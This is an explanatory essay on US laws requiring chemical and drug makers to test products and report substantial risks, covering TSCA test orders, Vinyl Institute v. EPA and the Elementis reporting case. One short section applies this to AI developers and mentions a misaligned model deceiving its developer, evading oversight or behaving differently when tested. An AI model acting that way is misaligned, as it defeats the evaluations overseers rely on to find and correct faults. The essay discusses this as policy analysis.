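# Legal duties to test products and report substantial risk in chemicals and drugs, and their lessons for investigating AI misalignment

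## Why the law compels companies to look for risks in their own products

Laws on chemicals and medicines require the companies that make these products to produce new information about their risks (a duty to test) and to pass on risk information they already have or later obtain (a duty to report). In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforce most of these duties. The EPA regulates pollution, pesticides and industrial chemicals. The FDA decides which medicines companies may sell and supervises them afterwards. The EPA's powers over industrial chemicals come from the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), which Congress amended in 2016. Drugs, pesticides, food and several other products are covered by other laws instead.

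The case for compulsion starts from the fact that a company pays for a safety test, and bears the cost of a bad result, while much of the benefit goes to workers, neighbours and customers. Some also goes to rival makers of the same chemical, who can use a published result without paying for it. The law professor Wendy Wagner argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that under these conditions it is "only rational for manufacturers to choose ignorance".

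### A worked example

Wagner cites 1982 estimates of $300,000 to $700,000 to test one chemical for cancer and birth defects, and a later figure of $2 million to $4 million for cancer testing alone. The numbers that follow are invented, though the price of the test is not far from these estimates.

Suppose a company sells a solvent. A test would cost $0.3 million and has a 10% chance of revealing a hazard. If it did, restrictions on the solvent would cost the company $50 million. The expected cost of looking is therefore

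0.3 + (0.10 × 50) = $5.3 million,

and not looking costs nothing now. Only $0.3 million of the $5.3 million is the price of the test. The other $5 million is the price of knowing, so a government that paid for the test outright would barely change the decision.

For the public, looking for the hazard is worth the cost. Suppose the hazard, if nobody finds it, will do $200 million of harm to people who work with the solvent. A 10% chance of preventing that harm is worth $20 million, nearly four times the cost of looking, but the company receives almost none of that benefit.

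If the law adds only a duty to report, a company that has not looked for risks has nothing to report, so not looking still costs nothing. Looking still costs $5.3 million if a bad result would have come out anyway, but the duty raises the cost if the company could otherwise have kept the result private. If half of all bad results would have stayed private, looking would cost 0.3 + (0.10 × 0.5 × 50) = $2.8 million without the duty, and the duty nearly doubles that, to $5.3 million.

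A duty to test penalises companies for not testing. It changes a company's decision only if the expected penalty (the size of the penalty times the chance of incurring it) is more than $5.3 million. A penalty of $6 million is enough if the agency penalises nine in ten of the companies that skip the test, but it must be more than $21 million if the agency penalises only a quarter of them.

| Legal situation (invented figures) | Expected cost of looking | Expected cost of not looking | Cheaper for the company |
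|---|---|---|---|
| No duty; half of bad results stay private | $2.8 million | $0 | Not looking |
| Duty to report only | $5.3 million | $0 | Not looking |
| Duty to test, expected penalty $2 million | $5.3 million | $2 million | Not looking |
| Duty to test, expected penalty $8 million | $5.3 million | $8 million | Looking |

Even in the last row, the company would rather find nothing. Suppose a sloppy test costs the same as a good one but catches only one in five of the hazards the good test would catch. The company's expected cost is then $0.3 million + (0.02 × $50 million) = $1.3 million, which is $4 million less than with the good test. So a law that requires testing has to specify the test, and somebody outside the company has to be able to tell a good study from a poor one.

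### Lawsuits, reputation and early repair

The example omits three reasons a company might look for risks without being told to: the threat of lawsuits, its reputation, and the value of fixing a fault early.

US courts recognise a manufacturer's duty to test its products, but *Deciphering the Chemical Soup* (Lin, 2010) explains why lawsuits do little to enforce that duty for slow-acting poisons. Nobody can sue over a failure to test alone. A person must first fall ill, then prove that the substance can cause the illness and that it did so in their case. That proof requires studies that often only the manufacturer has the knowledge and money to run. By contrast, someone injured by a defective power tool usually knows at once what happened and who made the tool.

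A company that never tests is therefore nearly immune from liability for latent harms. A company that does test faces what Wagner calls a "penalty for knowledge", because its own adverse study may become the plaintiffs' best evidence. Some courts excuse a company whose testing was state of the art, but others do not, and plaintiffs usually choose where the case is heard. A jury may also decide that a good testing programme fell slightly short. In the example, lawsuits over slow diseases tend to add to the $50 million and leave the zero unchanged. Wagner (2004) also argues that when the stakes are high, companies spend money on discrediting public research that points to harm. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2024) treats this control over the science as a way to postpone or reduce liability.

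Reputation is a weak incentive for similar reasons. Decades can pass between exposure and disease, and customers seldom trace an illness back to a product. A company also cannot easily profit from a clean result, because no study can show that a substance carries no risk, and consumers discount claims that a product is "safe", which any seller can make and few buyers can check. An untested chemical may even look better to buyers than a tested one with some sign of toxicity. Lin credits this last observation to the legal scholar Mary Lyndon's *Information Economics and Chemical Toxicity* (1989), which proposed more broadly that legislators write laws to encourage the production of information as well as its distribution.

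Of the factors omitted so far, early repair most clearly favours looking for hazards. A manufacturer can use test results to change the product's design, which no outside researcher can do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the solvent's hazard would cost the company $150 million if it surfaced by itself. Looking is then cheaper if the company thinks a real hazard has more than a 35% chance of surfacing. That condition is easy to meet for a fault that shows within months, but it may not be for a cancer that appears after 20 years, when the managers who made the decision may have changed jobs. Wagner cites research on this habit of deferral, in which executives take the short-term gain and leave before the company bears the cost.

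### How much testing companies did without a mandate

In 1984 the National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body, made the best early estimate of how much was known about the toxicity of several classes of substance. By its figures, which Wagner reproduces, there was no toxicity information for 25% of drugs and drug ingredients, 38% of pesticides and their ingredients, 46% of food additives and 56% of cosmetic ingredients. For other chemicals in commerce, most of which no law required anyone to test, the share was between 76% and 82%.

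The ranking fits the claim that companies test when the law makes them, but does not prove it. Some of the gap would exist under any law, because people swallow drugs and a drug's maker has to study what it does to the body to sell it at all. The same study also found that industrial chemicals with production above a million pounds a year had been tested no more often, and no better, than those with smaller volumes. This is harder to explain away, because if companies were testing in proportion to the number of people exposed, they should have tested the high-volume chemicals more often or better.

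In 1998, EPA looked again at the high-volume chemicals, the roughly 3,000 that companies made or imported at more than a million pounds a year. Lin reports that EPA found no public toxicity information for nearly half of them and a full set of basic toxicity data for 7%. The industry's trade association did its own analysis and found full screening data for 47%, which still leaves more than half without a full set.

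Government laboratories could not close a gap of this size. By 1987, according to Wagner, US agencies had nominated 594 substances for cancer tests in animals and the government had completed tests on 308. Each test took about six to eight years.

Wagner distinguishes "preventable" uncertainty, which persists because nobody has paid for the research, from uncertainty that science cannot resolve. A duty to test can reduce only the first kind. An example of the second is whether a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million. To show this with 95% confidence, an experimenter would have to dose three million animals and keep three million more as controls.

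### Three legal designs

Legislators have responded with three kinds of rules, which differ mainly in who has to act first. One kind requires companies to provide data before sale, another requires tests case by case, and the third requires companies to report what they learn.

Some laws require a company to provide safety data before it can sell a product. A US drug company has to submit laboratory studies and then run three phases of human trials before FDA will approve a medicine, and a pesticide maker has to give EPA the results of specified toxicity tests before it can register a new product. This is the strongest answer to the worked example, because a company that skips the tests gets no revenue from the product, and the agency does not have to catch companies that don't test. But trials before sale are often too short and too small to reveal every danger. Lin cites the litigation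 over the painkiller Vioxx and the antidepressant Prozac as evidence that trials can miss serious risks, which is one reason for requiring further studies after approval.

Under a case-by-case design, such as TSCA's for industrial chemicals, the agency must act first. GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994), a review by the audit office of Congress, noted that the act does not require routine testing. About 62,000 of the 72,000 substances then on EPA's inventory had already been in commerce when the agency began reviewing new chemicals in 1979. To demand tests on one of them, EPA had to establish a trigger, which is a fact or finding that must exist before a duty applies. It had to find either that the chemical may present an unreasonable risk or that people or the environment may be substantially exposed to it. The risk finding is circular because the agency needs some evidence of danger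 before it can require evidence of danger, and a company that has never looked has none to give. Until 2016, EPA could compel testing only by making a regulation, as Judge Henderson recounts in *Vinyl Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024). Since then, it has also been able to order named companies directly to test a chemical when it needs new information to evaluate the chemical's risks.

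A reporting duty applies only once a company has the information. TSCA requires companies to tell EPA when they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk of injury, and EPA based its case against the chemical company DuPont on this duty. Such a rule costs little to administer. It also covers information that a company comes across without looking for it, such as a cluster of sick workers or the results of a study run for another purpose. But it cannot make a company look for risks. For example, under TSCA's rules for new chemicals, a manufacturer must notify EPA at least 90 days before production begins and submit whatever safety test results it has. When the Office of Technology Assessment, then a research office of Congress, examined these notices in 1983, only about 17% contained any information on long-term safety.

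Duties to test and duties to report work better together than apart. If the law requires only reporting, the burden falls on companies that chose to investigate their products. Wagner observes that a company that volunteers bad news can expect a demand for more tests or a long proceeding over restrictions. A testing requirement also needs a reporting requirement, because otherwise companies could keep bad results to themselves.

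### The same incentive in AI development

Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend, including by deception or by evading oversight. In a misalignment investigation, the developer tests a model's behaviour, studies its internals or reviews its use to find out whether it is misaligned. The developer pays for the staff and computing time. If a finding obliges it to delay or restrict the model, it also loses revenue and falls behind competitors, while much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. The developer is therefore in much the same position as the solvent maker, and reporting duties like those in some AI laws do not by themselves change that. Early repair is probably worth more to an AI developer than to the maker of a slow carcinogen, because a model that deceives its developer is a defective product and endangers the company itself. But a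 clean result is worth less, because a misaligned model, unlike a solvent, might behave differently when it is being tested.

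## Orders to test industrial chemicals in the United States

Section 4 of TSCA lets EPA make companies test chemicals that are already on the market. Before 2016, EPA had to make a regulation each time, and the section produced few results. EPA can now instruct named companies directly through test orders, which it has used for 14 chemicals. It lost the first court ruling on that power in July 2024 and issued no further orders between October 2024 and mid-2026.

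### Test rules, 1976 to 2016

Under the 1976 act, EPA could require testing under either the risk trigger ("may present an unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment") or the exposure trigger, which also required that companies make the chemical in substantial quantities. Either way, EPA also had to find that existing data were insufficient to determine or predict the chemical's effects and that testing was necessary to fill the gap.

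The exposure trigger partly avoided the circularity of the risk trigger, because EPA could use it without any information about a chemical's toxicity. But it didn't help with chemicals made in small amounts, and EPA still needed figures on production and exposure, which the manufacturers knew better than it did.

GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1991) describes how EPA required companies to test chemicals. Twice a year, a committee of eight federal bodies recommended chemicals for testing. EPA then had a year either to start making a regulation or to explain publicly why it would not. If it went ahead, it published a proposed test rule. Companies that accepted the need for the tests could settle the details with EPA in a consent order. Otherwise, EPA had to issue a final rule, which companies could challenge in court.

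The Chemical Manufacturers Association, then the industry's main trade body, brought one such challenge. In 1988 the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit ruled for EPA in a decision on how much evidence the risk trigger required. The court held that the agency needed a "more-than-theoretical basis for inferring the existence of exposure", words that Judge Henderson quoted in the 2024 *Vinyl Institute* ruling, so EPA could infer exposure without measuring it. But the court also held that judges should examine the evidence for a test rule more closely than for most agency decisions, because Congress had meant TSCA's standard of review to be stricter than the ordinary one. Expecting that kind of review gives EPA good reason to spend a long time preparing its case.

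GAO reported that by September 1990, EPA had required tests on 76 chemicals that the interagency committee had recommended and on 68 from other sources. By June 1990, nearly 14 years after the act passed, EPA had complete results for 22 chemicals, when its inventory listed more than 60,000.

EPA did little with the test results it received. It had finished assessing 13 of the 22 chemicals and considered three of them dangerous. Two caused birth defects, and workers' exposure to them exceeded safe levels. One of these, used mainly to make nylon, affected an estimated 839,000 workers, and the other, used mainly in oil-based paints, about 400. The third dangerous chemical, an ingredient of marine paints, was highly toxic to fish. EPA's duty to act depended on whether a chemical posed a "significant" or "unreasonable" risk. It judged that none of the three did, so it restricted none of them.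 GAO questioned the basis for this judgement because EPA had no criteria for either term. EPA was also slow to warn the public about the three chemicals and to pass the results to other agencies.

EPA's guidance allowed five months to evaluate a set of test results, but the 13 completed evaluations took two years on average. GAO could not tell from EPA's files what had caused the delays, but it found that managers paid little attention to problems with the data. For one group of industrial solvents, EPA's scientists and an outside contractor agreed that the companies' tests did not adequately cover effects on the nervous system. Two years later, EPA had still not dealt with the problem. The results also reached few people. EPA kept summaries at its headquarters for anyone who came to look, but the major scientific journals and databases required peer review, which the TSCA studies had not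 undergone. The trigger was therefore only one of the obstacles in this period, since EPA was also failing to evaluate, use and circulate the test results it already had.

In 2005 GAO still put the number of chemicals for which EPA had ever required testing at fewer than 200. In 1998 EPA had invited manufacturers to supply basic toxicity data on high-volume chemicals voluntarily, and they agreed to do so for most of the chemicals on the list. If no company volunteered to cover a chemical, EPA's remedy was still a test rule.

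### What Congress changed in 2016

In 2015, a House committee recorded "persistent concerns" about EPA's slow pace. Congress amended the law in 2016 to require EPA to evaluate chemicals by set deadlines. When EPA designates a chemical as high priority, it must start a risk evaluation and finish it within three years, or three and a half with an extension. If the evaluation finds an unreasonable risk, EPA must regulate the chemical.

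A new provision, section 4(a)(2), allows EPA to require new information "by rule, order, or consent agreement" whenever the information is necessary for a risk evaluation. EPA has to find only that it needs the data to do a job Congress has given it, so it no longer needs evidence that a chemical may be dangerous before it can require the tests that might provide that evidence. EPA can use the same power for several other tasks, such as reviewing a new chemical, meeting another federal agency's request for toxicity data or, within limits, deciding whether a chemical should have high priority for risk evaluation.

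The two older triggers remain in section 4(a)(1). According to EPA's *TSCA Section 4 Test Orders*, the agency can now issue test orders based on them too.

In exchange for the lower trigger, Congress required EPA to explain itself. Before it issues an order under section 4(a)(2), EPA has to do four things:

1. Write a statement of need. This has to identify the need for the new information, describe how EPA used the information already reasonably available, justify any test on vertebrate animals, and say why an order is better than a rule or a consent agreement.
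2. Proceed in tiers. EPA starts with screening-level tests or an assessment of the available information, and uses the outcome to decide whether it needs more advanced tests. It can skip this stage if what it already knows justifies going straight to the advanced tests.
3. Consider alternatives to animals. These include existing toxicity data, computer models, and automated laboratory methods that screen large numbers of compounds.
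4. Choose the test method and the timetable. In doing so, EPA has to consider the relative costs of the possible methods and whether laboratories and staff are likely to be available.

An October 2024 order on a fluorinated chemical shows how the process works for companies. The Fluorotelomer Consortium, a trade association, attached the order to its court challenge, *Petition for Review* (2024). Each recipient had 30 days from the order's effective date to tell EPA whether it made or processed the chemical. The order covered any recipient that had done so in the previous five years, so a company could not avoid it by stopping production. There was no minimum volume for processors. If another company bought a recipient, the buyer took over the obligation.

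A company covered by the order then had three options. It could run the tests, alone or in a consortium. It could send EPA existing studies that the agency might have missed, and EPA would cancel any tests they made unnecessary. Or it could ask for an exemption because another company was doing the work, in which case it might have to reimburse that company. A company that ignored the order violated TSCA and could face penalties.

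### Vinyl Institute v. EPA

The first court case on the new power concerned 1,1,2-trichloroethane, a liquid used in chemical production. EPA gave it high priority in December 2019, so the agency had to complete the risk evaluation by June 2023. It published the scope of the evaluation in August 2020. In January 2021, EPA issued a first test order, which required a study of long-term toxicity to midges that live in sediment and studies of workers' exposure by inhalation and through the skin. In a second order, on March 24, 2022, EPA required seven companies to test the chemical's effects on reproduction in earthworms and birds. For the bird test, a laboratory would feed the chemical continuously to northern bobwhite quail.

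The seven companies formed a consortium under the Vinyl Institute, a trade organisation. In May 2022 the institute asked the D.C. Circuit to review the order, objecting only to the quail test. Ten days later it told EPA that the companies would carry out both tests.

EPA had estimated that the quail test would cost $288,283, close to the price of the solvent test in the worked example. If the seven companies had split this equally, each would have paid about $41,000. They are unlikely to have gone to court over that sum alone. An adverse result or a precedent that made test orders easy to issue could have cost them far more. The American Chemistry Council, a trade association for the wider industry, filed a brief on the institute's side. So did the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine and People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, which object to animal testing. The Environmental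 Defense Fund and the National Wildlife Federation supported EPA.

On July 5, 2024, the court struck down the order and sent the matter back to EPA. The opinion addresses six issues, and EPA won two outright and part of another. The opinion is therefore more mixed than E&E News suggested when it described the ruling as a blow to the agency's authority in Borst (2024), *DC Circuit tosses EPA chemical test orders*.

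| Issue | What the court decided | Who won |
|---|---|---|
| Need for new information | EPA had identified a gap in the data but had not explained how it used existing studies | Vinyl Institute |
| Use of vertebrate animals | EPA had only asserted that no alternative would work | Vinyl Institute |
| Tiered testing | EPA may assess available information instead of running screening tests, but had not shown that its assessment was adequate | EPA on the law, Vinyl Institute on the evidence |
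| Choice of an order over a rule or consent agreement | Speed is a sufficient reason | EPA |
| Birds' exposure to the chemical | EPA need not demonstrate a certain level of exposure first | EPA |
| Cost and laboratory capacity | EPA had published no evidence that it considered either | Vinyl Institute |

Walker, one of the three judges, agreed that the order should be set aside but did not join the two parts of the opinion in which the court ruled entirely for EPA.

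#### Reasons that EPA had not published

Most of EPA's losses came from keeping the reasons for its decisions in internal files that the companies saw only after they sued. In the order, EPA said that no available method could replace the quail test. Its court brief gave much more detail about the computer tools it had tried: one had found no chemicals similar enough to compare, another predicted hazards for aquatic species but not birds, and another dealt with cancer in humans.

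The data on mammals had the same problem. In the order, EPA noted that a long-term study of mammals existed, but did not name it or say whether its results could be extended to birds. An EPA official later told the court that toxicologists do not extend results this way because the anatomy and physiology of birds and mammals differ too much. Judge Henderson's opinion treats this as an explanation that belonged in the statement of need. The court also disregarded the cost estimate because it was in an unpublished spreadsheet.

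EPA argued that the judges should consider everything in the record, because TSCA tells them to review "the record taken as a whole". The court refused, citing the long-established principle that an agency's decision must be judged on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. EPA also warned that having to list every study it had considered would slow down evaluations that Congress wanted to speed up. This worry is reasonable, and the court partly accepted it by not requiring EPA to list every study. But EPA must publish enough to show why it needs new data and how it assessed the existing data.

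EPA could correct most of these faults by adding a few pages to an order. Laboratory capacity is an exception because the court found no sign, even in the internal files, that EPA had considered whether a laboratory would be available to do the work.

The court also refused to consider a report that the institute had commissioned from the consultancy Stantec, so in effect neither side could rely on evidence it first produced in court. The companies had 30 days to send the report to EPA in response to the order, and could have asked for more time. The court pointed out that EPA does cancel tests when companies send in good data, and that in April 2021 it had dropped a requirement for another chemical, triphenyl phosphate, after reviewing a study that a recipient submitted.

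#### Exposure does not have to come first

The Vinyl Institute also argued that EPA could not order the quail test until it had shown that birds encounter the chemical at potentially toxic levels. Accepting this argument would have recreated the old circular problem in a new form, because EPA would have had to prove exposure before it could ask about harm. The court replied that the argument "reverses the TSCA's allocation of burdens", because the act makes manufacturers and processors responsible for developing information about their chemicals. EPA must meet certain conditions before it issues an order, but it does not have to prove a given level of exposure. The 1988 ruling did not help the institute either, because that ruling interpreted the risk trigger in what is now section 4(a)(1), and EPA had issued this order under section 4(a)(2).

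EPA had some evidence of exposure. US Geological Survey monitoring had found the chemical in ground water, surface water, sediment and soil, and the judges mentioned this when they agreed that the bird data were necessary. They did not have to decide whether EPA could order a test with no sign of exposure. By the court's reasoning, an order that relies on the risk trigger in section 4(a)(1) must still meet the 1988 standard.

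#### The missed deadline

The deadline for the risk evaluation passed a year before the ruling. The lawsuit was one reason for the delay, but EPA had also used almost 27 of its 42 months before it ordered the quail test, and in June 2022 one of its officials told a Senate committee that many evaluations would miss their 2023 deadlines. The case took just over two years, and only about 13 months remained before the deadline when the institute filed it. A company that challenges an order late in an evaluation can therefore expect the deadline to pass before the court rules.

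The evaluation is now due by December 31, 2026, seven years after EPA gave the chemical high priority. A consent decree in a lawsuit by the Community In-Power and Development Association set this date, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). The decree required EPA to complete eleven evaluations during 2026, of which it had completed one by the end of June.

### Orders issued since 2021

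EPA issued orders on nine chemicals in January 2021 and further orders on eight of them in March 2022, all to get data for risk evaluations. Between June 2022 and October 2024, it issued five orders on per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS), a large family of synthetic compounds often called "forever chemicals" because they persist in the environment. That brought the total to 22 orders on 14 chemicals.

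EPA had planned many more orders. In early 2024 it projected about 14 a year through fiscal year 2026, about ten of them for PFAS. Its 2021 strategy for testing PFAS had divided the family into categories by structure and physical properties, so that results for one member of a category could inform judgements about the others, and had listed 24 candidates for a first phase of tests. *Pesticides and Chemicals 2025 Annual Report*, by the lawyers Prero, Culleen and colleagues, notes that two of the PFAS that EPA ordered companies to test were not among the 24. The other three PFAS orders were for candidates on the list. EPA's new administrator, Lee Zeldin, promised in April 2025 to implement a PFAS testing strategy under section 4, but EPA issued no test orders that year.

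The fifth PFAS order is the best guide to how EPA would use the power after the *Vinyl Institute* ruling. It covers 6:2 fluorotelomer acrylate, which is used to make plastics, resins, textiles and leather and is produced in quantities of one million to 20 million pounds a year. EPA relied on the risk trigger in section 4(a)(1), so it had to find that the chemical may present an unreasonable risk. It cited summaries of rodent studies that suggested changes in blood cell counts, organ size and behaviour, a chemical structure that suggested a cancer risk, and concerns about PFAS in general. An agency can therefore meet the risk trigger for a little-studied chemical by using what it knows about similar chemicals. EPA also expected the test results to be useful for more than a hundred PFAS with similar structures.

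The tests run in tiers, with the simple ones first:

- All recipients start with basic properties: melting and boiling points, vapour pressure, solubility in water, how strongly the chemical binds to soil, whether it tends to dissolve in fat or in water, and how quickly it breaks down in water at different levels of acidity.
- Depending on the breakdown result, they go on to laboratory tests of skin absorption and of damage to genes in bacterial and mammalian cells.
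- Only then come the animal studies. These begin with accumulation in fish and with how an animal's body absorbs and disposes of a swallowed dose. After that come tests of inhaled doses and of repeated dosing and reproduction in a single rodent species.

The order required the results of the basic tests within a year of its effective date, or within 390 days for the breakdown test. This sequence saves money and uses fewer animals, but the results that matter most for human health come last.

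The order's appendices also summarise the available data and give additional underlying information. *EPA Test Order May Mark Path Under Novel D.C. Circuit TSCA Precedent* (2024), in the trade newsletter Inside EPA, described the order as an early sign of how the agency would try to satisfy the court. Borst (2024), *EPA faces suit over 'forever chemicals' test order*, reported that the Fluorotelomer Consortium petitioned the D.C. Circuit in December 2024 to review the order, without stating specific complaints. National Foam, a maker of firefighting foam, had already challenged the first PFAS order, according to Bloomberg Law's *PFAS Test Order Challenged by Firefighting Foam Company* (2022).

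Environmental groups have complained, by contrast, that EPA orders too few tests. TSCA allows anyone to petition the agency for a test rule or order, and four citizen groups in North Carolina asked it to require tests on 54 PFAS that they believed were common in their community. EPA granted the petition but followed its own testing protocol instead of the groups'. A federal district court can review a petition afresh if EPA denies it but has no jurisdiction if EPA grants it, as Judge Agee explained when the groups' case reached another appeals court. EPA can therefore grant a petition and then require less testing than the petitioners asked for, and they cannot use this route to object. Companies can go to court to challenge an order they consider excessive, so EPA has more reason to avoid ordering too much testing than too little.

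It is too early to say that the orders have made chemicals safer. In 2021 and 2022, EPA ordered tests on triphenyl phosphate and two solvents, 1,1,2-trichloroethane and trans-1,2-dichloroethylene, to complete their risk evaluations. By the end of June 2026, it had not published a draft evaluation for any of the three, although it had released supporting technical documents for the two solvents. If EPA decides restrictions are necessary, it can impose them only after the final evaluations.

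### Industry's complaints about the tests

Some of the companies' objections are about whether a laboratory can carry out the tests. B&C Consortia Management, which runs testing consortia for recipients of orders, gave several examples in comments to EPA that appear in Bergeson & Campbell's *B&C® Consortia Management Comments Quoted in Inside EPA Article* (2026). The examples are specific, but they are one side's account, since Bergeson & Campbell is an affiliated law firm that also represents the Fluorotelomer Consortium in its lawsuit.

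In all nine orders of January 2021, EPA required companies to measure how much of the chemical reached workers' skin, using a hand-wipe protocol. According to the comments, the protocol was new to this purpose and nobody had validated it. Some of the equipment it called for was incompatible with the chemicals, and some was not on sale. If this is right, the companies could not make the measurement as EPA had ordered it, and any numbers they did produce would have been hard to interpret.

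For trans-1,2-dichloroethylene, the 2022 order required two studies of midge larvae in sediment, with the chemical added to the water above. The consortium's managers told EPA that the chemical's physical properties made such studies infeasible. EPA allowed a comparative trial, which they say confirmed this. The same order required measurements of emissions from foam adhesives or sealants that contained the chemical. The manufacturer was already phasing it out, so the laboratory had to use some of the last products made with it. The requirement was arguably justified, because old products can go on exposing people after production ends. The consortium's managers accept that EPA must evaluate past uses, but only if these lead to future exposure.

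The comments also say that EPA underestimates the cost of responding to an order, sets unrealistic timetables, pays too little attention to laboratory capacity, and runs an online reporting system whose faults cause further delays. The court in *Vinyl Institute* likewise found that EPA had not considered laboratory capacity. The comments add that the other seven orders from March 2022 have defects like those in the order the court struck down.

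EPA responds that orders are hard to write. For each one, its staff must decide which tests suit the chemical, estimate the economic burden, find every company that makes or processes it, and resolve confidentiality claims that would prevent the agency from publicly naming those companies. The agency also encourages recipients to share the testing and is willing to combine studies to save time, money and animals. These are fair points, but the main problem remains that a company knows more than EPA about how its chemical behaves in a laboratory and also benefits from delay. EPA therefore needs enough expertise of its own to distinguish a test that cannot work from one that the company would rather not do. It could handle this as it did in the trial on midge larvae, where it had the companies demonstrate that the test would fail instead of taking their word for it.

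### Why new orders are unlikely before mid-2027

In July 2026 Inside EPA reported that a court had stayed the first known case over a test order since the *Vinyl Institute* ruling. The case is probably the Fluorotelomer Consortium's challenge, which fits the description. While the stay lasts, the court won't decide whether the fuller explanation in the October 2024 order is good enough.

Beveridge & Diamond, a law firm that advises chemical companies, expects no new test orders until EPA has reviewed a set of unpublished health and safety studies due in 2027. The candidates for testing are five chemicals, including vinyl chloride and acetaldehyde, that EPA designated as high priority in December 2024. A separate TSCA rule requires companies to submit the studies, which cover these five chemicals and eleven others. EPA has postponed the deadline several times, most recently from May 2026 to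 May 21, 2027. The rule may change, because fuel and petrochemical manufacturers have challenged it in court and EPA is reconsidering it.

EPA has good reason to collect existing studies first, because the *Vinyl Institute* ruling obliges it to explain how it used the available information, and an order that overlooked a company's own study would be easy to challenge. The agency also has more alternatives to consider before it can justify an animal test, since in June 2026 it added 13 methods to its list of those that need no new vertebrate testing. But by then it had not published even a draft scope for the evaluation of four of the five chemicals, although the first drafts were due within three months of designation. Without a scope, EPA has difficulty identifying which information is missing.

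The postponement leaves very little time for testing. The evaluations of the five chemicals are due in December 2027, or June 2028 with the extension. If EPA issued orders the day after the studies arrived and allowed a year for the first results, as it did in October 2024, those results would come in late May 2028. EPA would then have about a month to assess them, order any further tests and complete all five evaluations.

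## The duty to report substantial chemical risks, and the reports EPA left unread

Section 4 of TSCA requires a company to test a chemical only after EPA tells it to, but the act's main reporting duty, section 8(e), applies without an order. Since January 1977, any company that makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical has had to "immediately inform" EPA when it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical poses a substantial risk to health or the environment. The act's only exception is for a company that actually knows EPA is already adequately informed.

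Congress added the duty after witnesses alleged that industry groups had withheld evidence that vinyl chloride and another chemical caused cancer, according to *In re Elementis Chromium, Inc* (2015), a ruling by EPA's internal appeals body, the Environmental Appeals Board. One witness said the government had been depending on "corporate good will" to learn of workers' deaths from lung cancer.

### How the duty works

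Congress gave EPA no explicit power to make regulations under section 8(e), so most of the detail is in guidance, which does not bind companies. EPA first issued the guidance in 1978 and published the current version in the Federal Register (2003).

Under the guidance, a company has obtained information once any officer or employee who can appreciate its significance has it. Those officers and employees also have a personal duty to report, but the company can relieve most of them of that duty by setting up an internal reporting procedure. The company must tell staff what to report and to whom, warn them of the federal penalties, and tell them in writing whether it passed their report to EPA. If it did not, it must remind them of their legally protected right to go to EPA themselves. The officials in charge of the company's reporting remain personally liable. According to EPA's *Toxic Substances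 Control Act Section 8(e)*, a page of answers to frequent questions, only the client has a duty to report tests run by an outside laboratory or consultant.

#### No duty to search

In the same answers, EPA explains that the section 8(e) duty covers information a company has and is "not intended to compel searches for information". It also covers what a prudent person in the company's position could be expected to know, and EPA warns that negligence or intentional avoidance is no excuse. A manager therefore can't escape the duty by leaving a laboratory's report unopened. But the warning would be hard to apply to a study that nobody has run, because there is no information yet to avoid.

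The pattern of reporting fits this. From 2022 to 2024, EPA received an average of 552 notices a year from about 35 companies. EPA explains in its *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request*, written to renew its permission to collect the notices, that nearly all of them come from large and medium-sized companies, mainly because these companies can afford toxicity tests. The paperwork is unlikely to deter smaller companies, because EPA estimates that a notice takes about 50 hours and costs about $5,000, much less than the price of a test.

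#### What "reasonably supports" means

The guidance defines a substantial risk as one "of considerable concern" because of how serious the effect is and how likely it is to occur. A company must ignore the chemical's economic benefits and the cost of restricting it. For the most serious effects, such as cancer, birth defects and death, it must also ignore how many people it thinks are exposed, because EPA treats the fact that a chemical is in commerce as sufficient evidence of exposure. For other effects, the level of exposure matters.

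For example, EPA's advice on acute poisons relies on the usual measure of toxicity, the dose that kills half the animals in a test. If that dose, when swallowed, is below 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the company should report the result whatever the exposure. If it is between 50 and 500 milligrams, whether the company should report depends on the exposure. Above 500, the company need not report.

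A company must report a substantial risk even if the evidence is preliminary or inconclusive, as long as it reliably attributes the effect to the chemical. EPA also tells companies not to hold back an animal study because they doubt its relevance to people. When a study supports a conclusion of substantial risk, the company must submit the whole study. The Environmental Appeals Board rejected an argument that a single sentence stating the conclusion was enough, because the conclusion rests on the study's methods, exposure measurements and data.

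#### Deadlines and penalties

EPA used to interpret "immediately" as within 15 working days. In 2003 it extended the deadline to 30 calendar days, partly to match a federal rule that discourages agencies from demanding paperwork sooner. Companies must still report emergencies such as spills by telephone as soon as they know of them.

Each day of failure to report is a separate violation. The maximum penalty was originally $25,000 a day, and inflation adjustments had raised it to $32,500 by 2004. Under its penalty policy, EPA charges the full daily rate only when the failure to report directly disrupted the agency's ability to deal with a serious risk. In other cases, it generally charges about a thirtieth of that rate. At the original maximum, the penalty for a year of not reporting would be about $9.1 million in the first kind of case and about $300,000 in the second.

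### Elementis and the exemption for corroborating evidence

EPA's guidance has widened the act's one exception. Since 1978, EPA has told companies that it considers itself adequately informed of any evidence that corroborates a well-established harmful effect. The exemption doesn't cover evidence that the effect is more serious than previously known, is of a different kind, or occurs at a lower dose. The case against Elementis Chromium, a manufacturer of chromium chemicals, shows how much a company can leave unreported under this rule.

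Scientists had known for decades that inhaling hexavalent chromium causes lung cancer. In 1998 a trade group that included Elementis commissioned Kenneth Mundt to study workers at four modern plants in the United States and Germany, largely because the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) was considering a stricter exposure limit. The final study, which Mundt delivered to Elementis in October 2002, linked heavy cumulative exposure to lung cancer. Joel Barnhart, a company official, decided that Elementis did not have to report it. He did not consult TSCA, the guidance or his colleagues.

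OSHA had an open request for this kind of data at the time. Elementis sent OSHA comments that criticised a rival study by Herman Gibb, an EPA scientist, but did not mention Mundt's. EPA learned of the Mundt study from newspaper articles in 2006, issued a subpoena for it in August 2008 and received it that November, more than six years after Elementis received it.

In 2013 an EPA administrative law judge fined Elementis $2,571,800 for 2,211 days of violation. The total included an extra 10% because the judge found the company had acted in bad faith. On March 13, 2015, the Environmental Appeals Board reversed the ruling and cancelled the fine.

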